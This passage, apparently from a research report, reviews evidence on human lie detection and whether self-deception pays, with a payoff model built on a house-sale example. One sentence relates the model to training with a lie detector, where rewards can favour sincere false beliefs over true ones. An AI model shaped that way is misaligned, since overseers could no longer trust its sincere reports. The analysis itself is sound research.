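An expert interrogator then questioned each student for about four minutes. He asked how they had known the answers they got right and what their partner would say in the next interview. He threatened an investigation if they had cheated to sabotage the study, but said that cheating for the money would not be so bad. All four cheaters confessed, no innocent student did, and the interrogator classified all 33 correctly. In a second experiment, five American federal agents conducted 89 interviews. The student or the partner had cheated in 40 of these cases, and the agents got confessions in 34 of them. They correctly judged whether cheating had occurred in 97.8% of all the interviews. Students who watched recordings of the interviews were right 79.1% of the time in the first experiment and 93.6% in the second.

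Confessions account for most of this success. In the second experiment, an interviewer who believed everyone who didn't confess would have been right in 83 of the 89 interviews, or 93.3%. The agents were right in 87, so they must have identified at least four of the six cheating cases in which nobody confessed. That is impressive, but six cases are a small basis for conclusions about how well people can tell when someone is lying.

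*Problems in expert deception detection and the risk of false confessions* (Vrij, Meissner and Kassin, 2015) criticized the experiments. According to the summary in *Accurate expert deception detection* (Levine and Blair, 2018), it argued that the task was so easy that anyone could have performed it perfectly, and that the results therefore showed no expertise. Levine and Blair reject this and maintain that the conditions for success are common outside the laboratory: what people say is informative in context, and the questioner can invite an honest confession. The objection that anyone could do the task matters little for the evolutionary argument, because if ordinary people can get liars to confess with a few well-chosen questions, ancestral listeners may have been able to do so too.

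Seeking a confession also tests sincerity, because it draws out what the speaker knows. A lying homeowner who is asked whether she would rather mention a problem now than face a lawsuit later may admit to the beams, while a self-deceiver has nothing to admit. The evidence on confessions supports von Hippel and Trivers more than any other evidence on questioning. But it comes from people who had cheated minutes earlier and faced professional interrogators, and nobody knows how often a neighbour's questions would work as well. Pressure can also produce false confessions, a danger Vrij, Meissner and Kassin name in their title, and these would get honest speakers and self-deceivers punished too.

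In *Police officers' ability to detect lies within a deception paradigm*, 11 experienced officers interviewed 234 men, some of whom had cheated while solving problems, and classified more than 90% of them correctly. That figure includes men who confessed. Among the 160 who did not, the officers were right about 140 (87.5%). How much skill this took depends on how many of the 160 were guilty, because an officer who believed every denial would have been right about all the innocent men.

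Levine's review *Active Deception Detection* finds that simply interacting with speakers and asking them questions gives results similar to passive observation. Accuracy can improve when questioners gather information to check what the speaker says, prompt cues strategically, or encourage admissions. According to Vrij, questions can even protect a liar, because people trust questioning to expose lies and tend to believe the speaker more than before when it produces no clear sign of one. Manners also limit questioning, since it seems odd in ordinary conversation to keep asking somebody to elaborate on what they have just said.

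The strategic use of evidence combines questioning with information that the questioner already has. *Reflections on self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011), a reply to commentaries, cites an experiment in which Hartwig and colleagues (2006) taught police trainees to hold back evidence until the suspect had committed to a story. Trained interviewers were correct about 85% of the time and untrained ones about 56%. For example, an officer who knows that a suspect's fingerprints are on a cash box might first ask where in the shop the suspect went and what he touched. An innocent customer is likely to mention the box, while a thief is likely to leave it out and so contradict the evidence. The thief leaves it out because he knows something, so sincerely believing his own story could remove part of the signal. But the method depends on the officer having the fingerprints, which would contradict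 a false story even if the suspect believed it.

Vrij has developed techniques that need no evidence and make lying harder by adding to the liar's mental load, encouraging people to say more, or asking unexpected questions. In a meta-analysis, Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) found 14 studies that compared this approach directly with standard interviews. Accuracy was 71% with the new techniques and 56% without them. In standard interviews, judges recognized 47% of the lies and 57% of the truths, so they accused liars only four percentage points more often than truthful people. With the new techniques, they recognized 67% of each, which widened that gap to 34 points.

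Levine disputed the evidence for this gain in *A Critical Look at Meta-Analytic Evidence for the Cognitive Approach to Lie Detection* (2018), which re-examined the meta-analysis. Adding mental load can also backfire, because honest people may struggle to remember true details while doing something else.

If the gain is real, it supports the part of Trivers' theory that concerns mental load. Suppose the buyer asks the owner what the beams looked like the last time she was in the loft. A liar has to make up a description of sound beams on the spot. A self-deceiver can easily and truthfully say that she has never been up there, though a careful buyer would then send the surveyor. Researchers sometimes add to the load by asking people to tell a story backwards. Ancestral listeners would not have done that, but they could have asked an unexpected question or encouraged a neighbour to go on talking.

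### Strangers and single meetings

Anderson, DePaulo and Ansfield (2002) followed pairs of same-sex friends over several months to test whether people learn to read someone they know well. They found that friends became better at telling each other's lies from truths as the friendship grew older. This supports von Hippel and Trivers, but it is one experiment on a few months of friendship, using stories told for research, so it provides little evidence about how well a sister can detect a sibling's lies after 20 years.

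Closeness also makes people more trusting. Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks found in 1986 that people in closer dating relationships were more confident in judging their partners and more inclined to believe them, and that this extra trust made their judgments less accurate. A wife may know her husband's habits better than anyone and still not use that knowledge to spot his lies, because she trusts him.

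Repeated contact could help even if each impression is weak. Suppose a listener hears a speaker's claims about the same matter on 25 occasions, and each occasion gives her an independent impression with a d-prime of 0.2. Averaging them would raise her d-prime to 1.0, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of impressions. That would make her nearly as good as the officers in the 2006 experiment.

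But impressions of the same person are not independent, since a naturally shifty face will bias all 25 impressions in the same direction. Repetition also gives the liar practice. It helps the listener only if the listener knows how the speaker looks when telling the truth and can allow for it. The third and fourth complaints should therefore be considered together, because relatives and neighbours have both this knowledge and the repeated meetings, while strangers in an experiment have neither.

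People who keep meeting also have more time to discover the facts. If the owner lies about the roof and sells the house to her neighbour's son, he will still know her when it leaks. He may never trust her again, but he will have discovered the lie from the leak rather than from how she told it.

### How people discover lies in daily life

In a 1996 diary study, DePaulo and colleagues asked 77 students and 70 other people to record their lies every day for a week. The participants reported that others had detected 15 to 23% of their lies. Von Hippel and Trivers treat such figures as a sign that lying carries a real risk, and a chance of detection of about one in five is not negligible for someone who lies often.

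The diary figure does not show that people are better at spotting lies in daily life. Judges in experiments catch 47% of lies, more than twice the share in the diaries, probably because people are more trusting in daily life. Levine (2014) built a theory around this presumption of honesty, which people abandon only sometimes. The diaries also lack a false-alarm rate, so nobody can calculate d-prime from them. The liars reported the discoveries, so the count leaves out listeners who kept their suspicions private.

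Above all, a percentage of detected lies does not show how people detected them. Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) investigated this in *How People Really Detect Lies* by asking students to recall an occasion when they had discovered that someone had lied to them. The most common routes were:

| How the lie came to light | Share of discoveries | Would sincere belief have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
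| Information from third parties | 38% | Usually not |
| Physical evidence | 23% | Usually not |
| Confession | 14% | Often |
| Behaviour or speech alone, at the time | Under 2% | Mostly |

Most of the remaining cases involved a combination of methods. At least three in five discoveries came from third parties or physical evidence, which are both ways of checking facts. In a murder inquiry Vrij describes, a suspect told detectives in detail how he had spent the afternoon at a market in a nearby village, but they knew the market had not taken place that day. His statement would have been just as false if he had honestly confused two afternoons.

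The two studies together allow a rough estimate of how often a liar's behaviour or speech exposes a lie at the time. If 23% of lies come to light, and under 2% of those are exposed this way, then the rate is fewer than one lie in 200. Confession exposes between one lie in 50 and one in 30. The estimate combines data from two different groups of people, and the lies that students remember discovering are probably more serious than those in the diaries.

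Park and colleagues recorded how people came to know that they had been deceived, which is not always how they began to suspect it. A buyer who feels uneasy about the owner's tone may ask the neighbours, hear about the leak and later report that he learned of the lie from a third party. If that happens often, von Hippel and Trivers could argue that sincere belief protects the speaker by preventing the suspicion that starts the search. The survey cannot rule this out, but it does show that people rarely confirm a lie from behaviour alone. A listener who had only behaviour to go on would therefore seldom have been sure enough to punish anyone.

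Von Hippel returned to the question of timing with Ernest Baker and others in *Detecting Deceptive Behaviour After the Fact* (2016), which considers judgments people make after an encounter. These are closer to how people discover lies in daily life than instant judgments of a video are. They support Trivers' theory only to the extent that they rest on what the speaker did during the encounter, rather than on facts the listener learned later.

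### Unconscious detection

People might also detect lies without being able to say that they have. Leanne ten Brinke, Dayna Stimson and Dana Carney made this claim in *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (2014). They showed people videos of suspects in a mock theft, some of whom had taken the money, and asked who was lying. People's answers were no better than chance. But when they had to connect the suspects' faces with words about honesty or dishonesty, they were slightly faster if a liar's face went with words such as "deceitful" and a truthful suspect's face went with words such as "honest". In a second experiment, the researchers found a similar effect when they flashed a suspect's face too briefly for people to notice.

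If listeners have such a sense, it could put pressure on liars even though the listeners judge poorly when asked whether someone is lying. A buyer might feel uncomfortable with the lying owner and choose another house without ever thinking that the owner lied.

Levine and Bond replied in *Direct and Indirect Measures of Lie Detection Tell the Same Story* (2014) that the indirect effects were no larger than the small effects researchers usually find when they ask people for a verdict. The direct verdicts in these experiments had been unusually poor, which made the indirect measures look better. Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg then reanalysed the data in *No Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (2015) and pointed out that the average difference between reaction times to liars and to truthful people can be statistically significant even if the times overlap so much that they barely help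 to identify a liar. When they used the reaction times to classify individual suspects, the classifications were about as inaccurate as the direct verdicts.

The reanalysis is hard to rebut, because a liar's risk depends on how well the listener can tell her from an honest speaker. The claim also needs evidence that people act on these faint reactions, since a difference of a few hundredths of a second in sorting words does not show that anyone would refuse a deal.

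### What Vrij's objections leave standing

Vrij argued that von Hippel and Trivers lacked evidence that people are good lie detectors. Von Hippel and Trivers headed their answer with the claim that people's ability to detect deception remains unclear, but they concluded that none of their critics' questions required a major change to the theory. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a theory that depends mainly on good lie detection can't gain much support from it if it is unclear whether people have that ability.

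The objection about questioning has the best support, because a well-aimed question can make a liar confess or invent something, while a speaker who believes what she says has no lie to confess or protect. Familiarity with the speaker may help a little. Police officers detect lies better when the stakes are high, but their success could come largely from the content of the statements. Repeated contact helps mostly by giving the facts time to emerge. On present evidence, experiments understate how often lies come to light much more than they understate how often a listener can see that a speaker does not believe her own words. The first premise of the case against adaptive self-deception, that people detect lies poorly, still holds for people who only watch and listen. It is less secure for those who know the speaker and ask the right question, and no study has measured how much sincere belief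 would help a speaker facing them.

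## Why people might be poor at spotting lies, and what each explanation implies

Strangers watching a video accuse liars only about eight percentage points more often than they accuse honest speakers. Trivers' critics conclude that liars have never had much to fear from watchful listeners. But how well people detect lies today is an uncertain guide to the pressure liars faced in the past, because several different histories could have produced the same poor detection. Speakers may have become too good at lying for listeners to catch them. Lies may be too rare to be worth watching for, or listeners may protect themselves by checking claims instead of faces. Lying may also never have produced reliable signs. More than one of these explanations may be true, but they have different implications for adaptive self-deception.

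### Speakers may have won the arms race

Like Trivers, the philosopher David Livingstone Smith claims in a book on lying that there was an evolutionary arms race between lying and lie detection. Such a race would seem to make people good at spotting lies. *Why We Lie; Deception at Work*, a review of the book in The Wilson Quarterly, discusses the claim alongside the many studies that found body language and manner of speech to be poor guides to honesty. Those studies don't rule out an arms race, since listeners would also do badly if lying had improved more than lie detection.

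Self-deception could have brought about such a victory by making sincerity uninformative. Suppose 100 owners all say that their roofs are sound, 30 of the roofs leak, and buyers can always tell whether an owner believes what she says. If all 30 owners of leaking roofs are lying, every sincere assurance is true, and the buyers' skill is very useful. If 15 of the 30 have deceived themselves, 85 owners are sincere and 70 of them are right, so a sincere assurance is true 82% of the time. If all 30 have deceived themselves, the figure falls to 70%, the share of roofs that are sound. The skill is then useless, and it will decay under natural selection if maintaining it takes any resources. On this account, our ancestors were good at detecting lies and lost the ability after self-deception made it useless.

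Lie-detection experiments are a problem for this account because the liars in them have not deceived themselves. If people miss lies because liars sincerely believe what they say, judges should usually disbelieve these liars, but they believe them almost as often as they believe honest speakers.

A defender of Trivers can answer that listeners who have lost the skill of spotting lies will miss conscious liars too. But a conscious liar is then as safe as a self-deceiver, and she can still act on the truth, for example by putting a bucket under a leak she has denied. Because she does better, conscious lying spreads, sincere assurances become more reliable again, and listeners who can recognize them regain an advantage. The population might alternate between the two kinds of deceiver, or it might settle at a mixture in which both do equally well. In that mixture listeners would have to keep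 some skill, since conscious liars would otherwise do better. Listeners with no skill and harmful self-deception could exist together only until selection removed the self-deception.

Another defence of adaptive self-deception is that people save it for falsehoods that matter, while experiments mostly use trivial ones. If so, important lies told knowingly should be easy to detect. Hartwig and Bond compared highly motivated liars with other liars and found little sign that the motivated ones were easier to detect.

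The arms race therefore weakens the critics' inference but doesn't give Trivers much support. Listeners may once have put heavy pressure on liars, as he supposed, but better acting would have fooled them just as well as self-deception, with less harm to the speaker.

### Lies may be too rare to look for

Levine's truth-default theory attributes poor lie detection to how people ordinarily listen. Most people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and listeners believe them unless something triggers suspicion. Usually, listeners do not even consider that a speaker might be lying. David Clare, who worked with Levine, asked people to list their thoughts about what a speaker had said. When nobody had raised the question of honesty, fewer than 5% mentioned it. According to *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, people's accuracy at detecting lies as they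 hear them approaches zero in such conditions.

In his first experiment, as a graduate student, Levine tried to make participants suspicious, but they still leaned towards believing what they heard. He put this down to flawed or lazy thinking. He now considers it adaptive, because communication depends on trust and because people are mostly honest, so believing them is usually right.

Much of the evidence that lies are rare comes from *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (Serota, Levine and Boster, 2010). In an online consumer survey, 1,000 American adults reported how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours to family, friends, business contacts, acquaintances and strangers, face to face or by other means. They averaged 1.65 lies, but 59.9% reported none. Half of the lies came from 5.3% of the participants, who averaged almost 16 each. Without this group, the average falls to about 0.9.

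The exact figures are uncertain. The Psychologist reports that only 24.4% of a British sample claimed not to lie on a typical day, and notes that it is odd to trust prolific liars to describe their own lying. Serota and Levine (2014) defend such surveys by citing research in which self-reported lying correlated with other measures of lying. Serota (2021) also warns that short studies may mislead readers about individual differences. Someone who reports 16 lies in one day may be a habitual liar or may have had an unusual day.

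The survey's definition of a lie matters more for Trivers's theory. The survey told participants that most people think a lie occurs whenever someone intentionally tries to mislead. Self-deceivers would have no reason to report their false statements, so people who sincerely misled one another would look honest in these figures. The survey therefore supports the claim that conscious lies are rare, but it cannot show that deception in general is rare.

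Whether trust is efficient also depends on what is at stake. Suppose one statement in 100 is a lie, and a listener loses 20 units by believing a lie and one unit, in wasted effort and goodwill, by doubting a true statement. Over 100 statements, a listener who believes everything loses 20 units, while one who doubts everything loses 99, even if doubt always protects him from lies. If believing the lie would lose him 5,000 units, as a lie about a roof might, he loses far less by doubting everything. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* likewise recommends trust where most statements are honest and a lie would do little harm, and suspicion where lies are common or harmful.

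Truth-default theory therefore supports the critics' second premise, that liars face little pressure from listeners who read behaviour. The support is clearest for small everyday lies. For serious lies, Levine lists several possible triggers for suspicion: an obvious motive to lie, a dishonest-seeming manner, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts, and a warning from someone else. A self-deceiving owner still has a motive to praise her roof, and the neighbours can still warn the buyer. Sincerity might improve her manner, but Levine finds that how honest people seem has little to do with whether they are lying, so believing her own story may not help her if she naturally seems shifty.

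Levine suspects that judges beat chance only because a few people are terrible liars. Judges accuse 47% of liars and wrongly accuse 39% of truthful speakers. If they accuse terrible liars every time and other liars 39% of the time, roughly 13% of liars must be terrible. Believing their own lies would cut the terrible liars' risk of accusation from 100% to 39%, but it would not lower the risk for the other 87%. Selection could have helped this minority by making them deceive themselves. It could also have made them lie as well as everyone else, which most people can already do without giving up accurate beliefs.

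The psychologist Chris Street (2016) also regards truth bias as useful, arguing that when people are unsure, guessing that a statement is true is a smart strategy because most statements are. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare this account with truth-default theory. Both treat people's judgments as adaptive, but Street holds that people reason from whatever information is available, while Levine holds that the benefits of efficient communication outweigh those of catching lies on the spot. If Levine is right, listeners could miss useful signs of lying because they aren't looking for any. Street's account counts more against Trivers's theory, because it implies that listeners would use a speaker's manner if it were very informative, and their reliance on trust suggests that it is not.

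Truth bias could also have a social cause. ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) suggest that it is consistent with the social harm a person risks by accusing someone of lying. A listener who noticed a lie might keep quiet to avoid a quarrel but still refuse the deal, so liars would face pressure even when nobody accused them. Reluctance to accuse can explain why people call so few statements lies, but it does not explain a d-prime of about 0.2, because it makes people less likely to call any statement a lie, whether it is true or false.

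### Listeners may check claims instead of faces

People who seldom notice lies could still have good defences against false information. Humans depend heavily on communication, which leaves them open to accidental and deliberate misinformation. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that for communication to remain worthwhile, people must have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance" that guard against this risk. Hugo Mercier, a co-author, developed the idea in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. People compare what they hear with what they already believe, weigh the speaker's reasons, and keep track of whose information has proved reliable.

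A judge watching a video of a stranger can rarely do any of this, because the judge usually knows nothing about the event or the speaker's record. J. Pete Blair, Levine and a colleague ran ten studies in which judges could use knowledge of the context to assess what people said, and accuracy improved substantially.

If this explanation is right, listeners have put pressure on deceivers, but mostly by checking facts. A buyer who knows that a roof is 60 years old will doubt that it has never needed repair, however sincerely the owner says so. People's poor performance in lie-detection experiments would then understate how hard it is to deceive them, but that difficulty would give deceivers no reason to believe their own falsehoods.

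Mercier argued in a 2011 reply to von Hippel and Trivers that self-deception could even make a speaker easier to catch. A house seller who knows her roof leaks can adjust her lie to the listener. She can say less to a surveyor than to a first-time buyer, and back down when somebody mentions the stain. A seller who has deceived herself lacks the information to do this, so she may give the same assurance to a roofer who has already seen the beams.

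Defenders of Trivers can reply that people deceive themselves mainly about things that are hard to check. A homeowner with water dripping onto her bed is unlikely to persuade herself that the roof is sound, but one with an old brown stain on the ceiling might. Self-deception that is limited to plausible claims will seldom lead a speaker into an obvious contradiction, which largely answers the charge that self-deceivers are easy to catch. But a conscious liar can also choose plausible falsehoods, and the same lack of evidence will protect her, so the reply makes self-deception look less risky without showing that it has a benefit.

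The case for adaptive self-deception is stronger if listeners check for consistency. If a buyer asks about the roof in March and again in June, a liar may forget what she invented, while an owner who believes her answer only has to report the same belief twice. Comparing the two answers is therefore partly a test of sincerity. But Levine considers agreement with outside facts a more useful guide than internal consistency, so this advantage may be small.

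Self-deceivers benefit less if listeners are vigilant about sources. If the roof leaks a month after the sale, the buyer will trust the owner less next time, whether she lied or believed what she said. He may also learn that owners who stand to gain from a claim are often sincere and wrong. Listeners who learn this will give less weight to sincerity, so speakers will gain less from deceiving themselves.

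### Lying may never have produced reliable signs

The explanation most damaging to Trivers's theory is that lying never showed in people's behaviour. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, sets out the reasoning shared by theories that say it does. Like Trivers, they all start by assuming that lying puts people in a different state of mind from telling the truth, and that this state changes how they behave.

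Other theories reject that assumption. Bella DePaulo has argued that honest and deceptive speakers are mostly in similar positions, since both want to make a good impression. Steven McCornack and colleagues propose that people use the same mental processes to produce truthful and deceptive messages. If a lying owner and an honest one are both anxious to sell and choosing their words carefully, a buyer would see little difference if the liar came to believe his own story.

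Research on cues gives this view some support. Levine describes a "decline effect", in which the differences between liars and truthful speakers shrink as evidence accumulates. In a 1981 meta-analysis, liars' voices were higher in pitch by 2.26 standard deviations, which would have made lying easy to hear, but in a 2003 meta-analysis the difference was only 0.21. The difference for pupil dilation fell from 1.49 to 0.39. The remaining differences mean that lying sometimes affects the body, but they are far smaller than the early studies suggested.

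If conscious lying never gave ancestral listeners useful signs, the arms race that Trivers described could not have started, because there would have been no signs for self-deception to hide. Modern evidence can't rule out that liars once showed signs that selection later removed. But liars today still have the same fears and limited attention that are supposed to produce those signs. If these rarely give liars away now, a defender of Trivers has to explain why they did so in the past.

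One possible answer is that people evolved in small, stable groups, where relatives and neighbours could learn the personal habits that gave a particular liar away. Lying could then have produced reliable signs for the listeners who mattered most in human evolution, even if a study of strangers would find no average difference between liars and truth-tellers. Direct support is thin and comes mainly from the one study of friends over a few months.

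Small groups also make many kinds of self-deception useless. People who have hunted with a man for 20 years know how well he shoots, and his sincere belief that he is the best archer won't change their minds. Neighbours who talk to one another would soon expose false claims about food, property or where somebody spent the night. In such a group, what people already knew or could find out could have limited deception so much that a speaker's voice and face hardly mattered.

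A defender of adaptive self-deception can reply that neighbours cannot check everything. When a man promises to return a favour next winter, no fact yet exists that could prove him wrong. His neighbours can consider his record, but they also have reason to ask whether he means it. In small groups, adaptive self-deception is therefore more plausible about intentions, loyalties and feelings than about skills such as archery. People's tendency to think themselves more moral than average fits this pattern, but their tendency to expect fewer accidents than average fits it less well.

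In *Get thee to a laboratory*, psychologist David Dunning (2011) argues that many psychological findings oppose the theory of adaptive self-deception and that researchers need to test it experimentally. As an alternative, he suggests that people may deceive others better by not caring about the truth than by deceiving themselves. An owner who says "the roof's fine" without having any opinion about it has no secret to protect, and no false belief to mislead her when she decides whether to store furniture in the loft.

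This indifference has drawbacks in a small group. Neighbours can ask the speaker how she knows, or whether she would bet her own food on it, and she may hesitate where a believer would not. They will also learn that her word is worth little. But a self-deceiver who accepts the bet loses it, and her neighbours will learn not to rely on her either. Self-deception has a clear advantage only where listeners test a speaker's conviction and rarely discover the facts, which again limits it to promises and feelings.

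### Fridland's dilemma

Ellen Fridland (2011), in *Reviewing the logic of self-deception*, argues that describing motivated beliefs and their social benefits as self-deception creates logical difficulties, including a dilemma. If people are good at detecting deception, they should detect their own, since nobody has better access to their thoughts. If they are bad at it, they can easily deceive others without deceiving themselves, so self-deception has no purpose. The dilemma does not depend on how people came to be poor lie detectors.

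Von Hippel and Trivers reply that people are motivated to detect other people's deception but not their own. The buyer wants to find out whether the owner is lying because he will have to pay for the roof, while the owner has no wish to investigate a belief that suits her. The skills may also differ, since being able to hear tension in another person's voice doesn't help someone notice that she has been avoiding the loft.

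The reply is strongest if self-deception requires only a motivated bias in how people search for information. The owner who never climbed the ladder isn't hiding any knowledge of the beams, so even someone very good at spotting lies would not catch her in one. The dilemma is harder to resolve under Pinker's stricter definition, because the part of the mind that receives the false version has to be easier to fool than a buyer.

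The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey raises a difficulty for this reply. In *It takes a thief to catch a thief* (2011), he argues that people who are blind to their own deceit are likely to lose insight into deceit by others. An owner who knows how she talked herself out of looking in the loft can recognize the same evasions in the seller of her next house, but she may miss them if she has hidden her own from herself. Since everybody is sometimes a speaker and sometimes a listener, the spread of self-deception would then make listeners worse at detecting deception and reduce the pressure that favoured self-deception.

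The evidence shows that people have a small ability to detect lies, which varies with the situation, but the other half of the dilemma treats detection as either good or bad. Self-deception can have a net benefit even if listeners are poor lie detectors, provided they punish conscious liars often enough, compared with sincere speakers, that avoiding this punishment outweighs the harm of holding a false belief.

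### Whether a sincere speaker can deceive

Fridland also objects that a person who has deceived herself is no longer deceiving anyone else when she speaks. This goes further than Vrij's point that a sincere speaker is not lying. If Fridland is right, the theory is self-defeating, because successful self-deception removes the deception it was supposed to assist.

Her conclusion follows only if the whole deception has to happen at the moment of speaking. Von Hippel and Trivers place it earlier, in the biased search for information. On the day of the sale, the self-deceiving owner holds the same false belief and gives the same assurance as the honest owner who searched the loft and missed the leak. They differ in what they did two winters before, when the honest owner looked and the other found reasons not to. Levine's account of trust is awkward for Trivers, but Levine agrees with him here,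 since he counts a message as deceptive if it has a deceptive purpose or function, even an unconscious one.

Defenders of adaptive self-deception who give this reply must show that the habit of avoiding unwelcome facts exists because it misleads others. But people may avoid bad news just for comfort. An owner who dreads a repair bill may stay out of the loft even if she never plans to sell. If she later sold and reassured the buyer, that assurance would be a side effect of her fear. Defenders therefore need evidence that people avoid unwelcome facts more when they have somebody to persuade than when only their own peace of mind is at stake.

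## How strong detection must be before sincerity pays

When strangers judge recorded statements, they accuse liars 47% of the time and honest speakers 39% of the time. A speaker who believes her own falsehood might therefore be accused eight fewer times per hundred statements than if she lied knowingly. Whether the false belief benefits her overall depends on what she stands to gain, how much an accusation would harm her and how much the belief harms her other decisions. The model below is this report's own illustration of how these quantities combine. It can show what must be true for self-deception to be beneficial, but not what happened in human evolution.

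### Three ways to answer the buyer

The owner of the leaking house can admit the leak, lie about it, or deceive herself and then sincerely call the roof sound. Her payoff depends on five quantities:

- h, the hit rate, is the chance that the buyer disbelieves a conscious liar.
- f, the false-alarm rate, is the chance that he disbelieves a sincere speaker.
- G is what the owner gains if he believes a false assurance.
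- L is what she loses if he disbelieves her.
- c is the harm that a false belief does to her own decisions, such as storing furniture in the loft.

Her average payoffs are:

honesty = −fL

conscious lie = (1 − h)G − hL

self-deception = (1 − f)G − fL − c

An honest owner gains nothing by admitting the leak, and she loses L if the buyer suspects her of hiding something worse. (Buyers seldom doubt an admission, so this slightly overstates the risk of honesty, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of deceiver.) The liar gains G if the buyer believes her and loses L if not. The self-deceiver is as sincere as an honest speaker, so she runs the same risk of being disbelieved, but she loses c whether or not the buyer believes her.

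Subtracting the liar's payoff from the self-deceiver's gives:

self-deception − conscious lie = (h − f)(G + L) − c

So self-deception beats lying when (h − f)(G + L) is greater than c. G and L are added because an accusation takes away the gain and imposes the loss. The condition uses the gap h − f rather than the hit rate alone because a buyer who is equally suspicious of everyone gives a liar no reason to become sincere. If the gap is zero, the self-deceiver does worse than the liar by exactly c, which is the handicap Pinker described with his thermometer.

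At the rates strangers achieve, the gap is 0.08, so G + L must be more than 12.5 times c. If the buyer instead had a detector that caught 95% of liars and wrongly accused 1% of sincere speakers, the gap would be 0.94, and G + L would only have to exceed about 1.06 times c.

Now suppose G and L are both 5 and c is 1. Against an ordinary buyer, the liar averages 0.53 × 5 − 0.47 × 5 = 0.30 and the self-deceiver averages 0.61 × 5 − 0.39 × 5 − 1 = 0.10, so lying does slightly better. Against the buyer with the strong detector, the liar averages −4.50 and the self-deceiver averages 3.90.

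The first result is sensitive to c, the harm from the false belief. If c were 0.7 instead of 1, self-deception would come out ahead by 0.10. Critics who infer a negligible advantage from weak detection therefore need an estimate of how harmful false beliefs are, and so do defenders of Trivers.

### How large the stakes must be

The threshold is c divided by the gap, so it is easy to calculate for the listeners in earlier experiments.

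| Listener | Accuses liars | Accuses honest speakers | G + L must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges of standard interviews | 47% | 43% | 25c |
| Strangers watching recordings | 47% | 39% | 12.5c |
| Judges of interviews with Vrij's newer techniques | 67% | 33% | 2.9c |
| Police officers judging real suspects (2006) | 73% | 30% | 2.3c |
| The hypothetical strong detector | 95% | 1% | 1.06c |

These thresholds are minimums, because the calculation assumes that sincere belief eliminates the whole gap. Some accusations result from thin or implausible stories, which sincerity does not improve. If half of the strangers' eight points came from such content, sincerity would spare the owner only four accusations in a hundred, and the threshold would double to 25c. The police officers' result may need to be reduced by more, since they may have relied mostly on what suspects said.

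Severe punishment could support Trivers's argument, because if a community exiled liars, L could be hundreds of times larger than c, and even a small gap would favour sincerity. But a community that exiled people on the strength of ordinary impressions would also exile 39% of its honest speakers. People who take accusations seriously need stronger evidence before making one, which narrows the gap. With a d-prime of 0.20, listeners who want to accuse no more than 1% of honest speakers will catch only about 1.7% of liars. The gap is then 0.7 percentage points, and G + L must exceed roughly 150c. Exile might still be bad enough to meet that threshold, but a lost sale or a quarrel probably would not.

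Ordinary trust has a similar effect. The earlier estimate from diaries and recollections is that a liar's behaviour or speech alone exposes fewer than one lie in 200 when the lie is told. At that rate, the threshold would be above 200c even if listeners never accused an honest speaker. Unspoken suspicion could lower the threshold, since a buyer can walk away without accusing anyone, but the estimate doesn't cover such buyers.

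Self-deception is more beneficial when one false belief helps in many conversations. Suppose a man believes he is a more loyal friend than he is, and this belief helps him with 20 neighbours, each of whom judges him separately. If c is the total harm from the belief, and G and L are the stakes with each neighbour, the condition becomes 20(h − f)(G + L) > c. At the strangers' rates, G + L need only exceed 0.63c. The house owner doesn't get this advantage, because she sells the house once. By this calculation, self-deception works better for beliefs that people can present repeatedly and seldom have to act on, such as a flattering view of their own morals. However, a liar who tells 20 neighbours the same thing also gets practice, and a belief that lasts for years has more chances to do harm.

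### What a fact check changes

Suppose the buyer also sends a surveyor with probability q, and the surveyor always finds the leak. If the surveyor comes, either deceiver loses L, while an honest owner loses nothing because the report confirms what she said. If no surveyor comes, the earlier payoffs apply. The self-deceiver loses c in both cases.

With G and L at 5 and c at 1, the average payoffs are:

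| Buyer | Honesty | Conscious lie | Self-deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary buyer, no surveyor | −1.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Strong detector, no surveyor | −0.05 | −4.50 | 3.90 |
| Ordinary buyer, surveyor half the time | −0.98 | −2.35 | −2.95 |
| Strong detector, surveyor half the time | −0.03 | −4.75 | −1.05 |

Honesty is the best strategy if the surveyor visits often enough. With an ordinary buyer, the surveyor must visit in about 31% of sales, and with a strong lie detector, about 40%. The strong detector makes more visits necessary because he believes nearly all sincere owners, including those who have deceived themselves, whereas the ordinary buyer wrongly doubts 39% of them. A self-deceiver's assurance is therefore worth more to her with the strong detector when no surveyor comes.

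Fact checks also reduce the advantage of self-deception over lying. The condition becomes (1 − q)(h − f)(G + L) > c, because sincerity helps only when nobody checks the roof. If the surveyor comes half the time, G + L must exceed 25c with an ordinary buyer, up from 12.5c.

Very harmful false beliefs can have the same effect. Without a surveyor, honesty pays better than self-deception when c exceeds (1 − f)G, which is 3.05 for the ordinary buyer and 4.95 for the strong detector. Even then, an owner facing an ordinary buyer does better to know about the leak and lie. The harm gives her a reason to believe the truth, but she will tell the buyer only if something else makes lying unprofitable.

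Checking whether speakers are sincere favours sincere belief, whether or not that belief is true. True beliefs are favoured only when claims are checked against the facts or when false beliefs harm whoever holds them. The same reasoning applies when training rewards replace profits from a sale, as *What training with a lie detector selects for* explains.

In the model, a liar and a self-deceiver face the same penalty when the surveyor finds the leak, although buyers may be more lenient towards a sincere mistake (see *Benefits of self-deception that need no lie detector*). The model also keeps the buyer's behaviour fixed, whereas real listeners change their habits when they meet more deceivers. Published models cover some of these points more fully.

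### Models in which self-deception evolves

*Self-deception in an Evolutionary Game* (Byrne and Kurland, 2001) addresses a disagreement between Trivers and the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, who had argued that self-deception does more harm than good. It uses the hawk–dove game, a standard model of animal conflict in which two animals want the same food and each can fight for it (hawk) or give way (dove). A hawk takes the food from a dove, but two hawks risk injury.

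Byrne and Kurland gave each player a divided mind. One part, the "hunger daemon", assesses what the player could win, and another, the "fear daemon", assesses what a fight could cost. When the two disagree, the player is ambivalent about fighting. Types of player differ in how they resolve this disagreement. Some do so by deceiving themselves, which can change their beliefs before or after the players display to each other. After the display, the players update their beliefs and commit to fighting or giving way.

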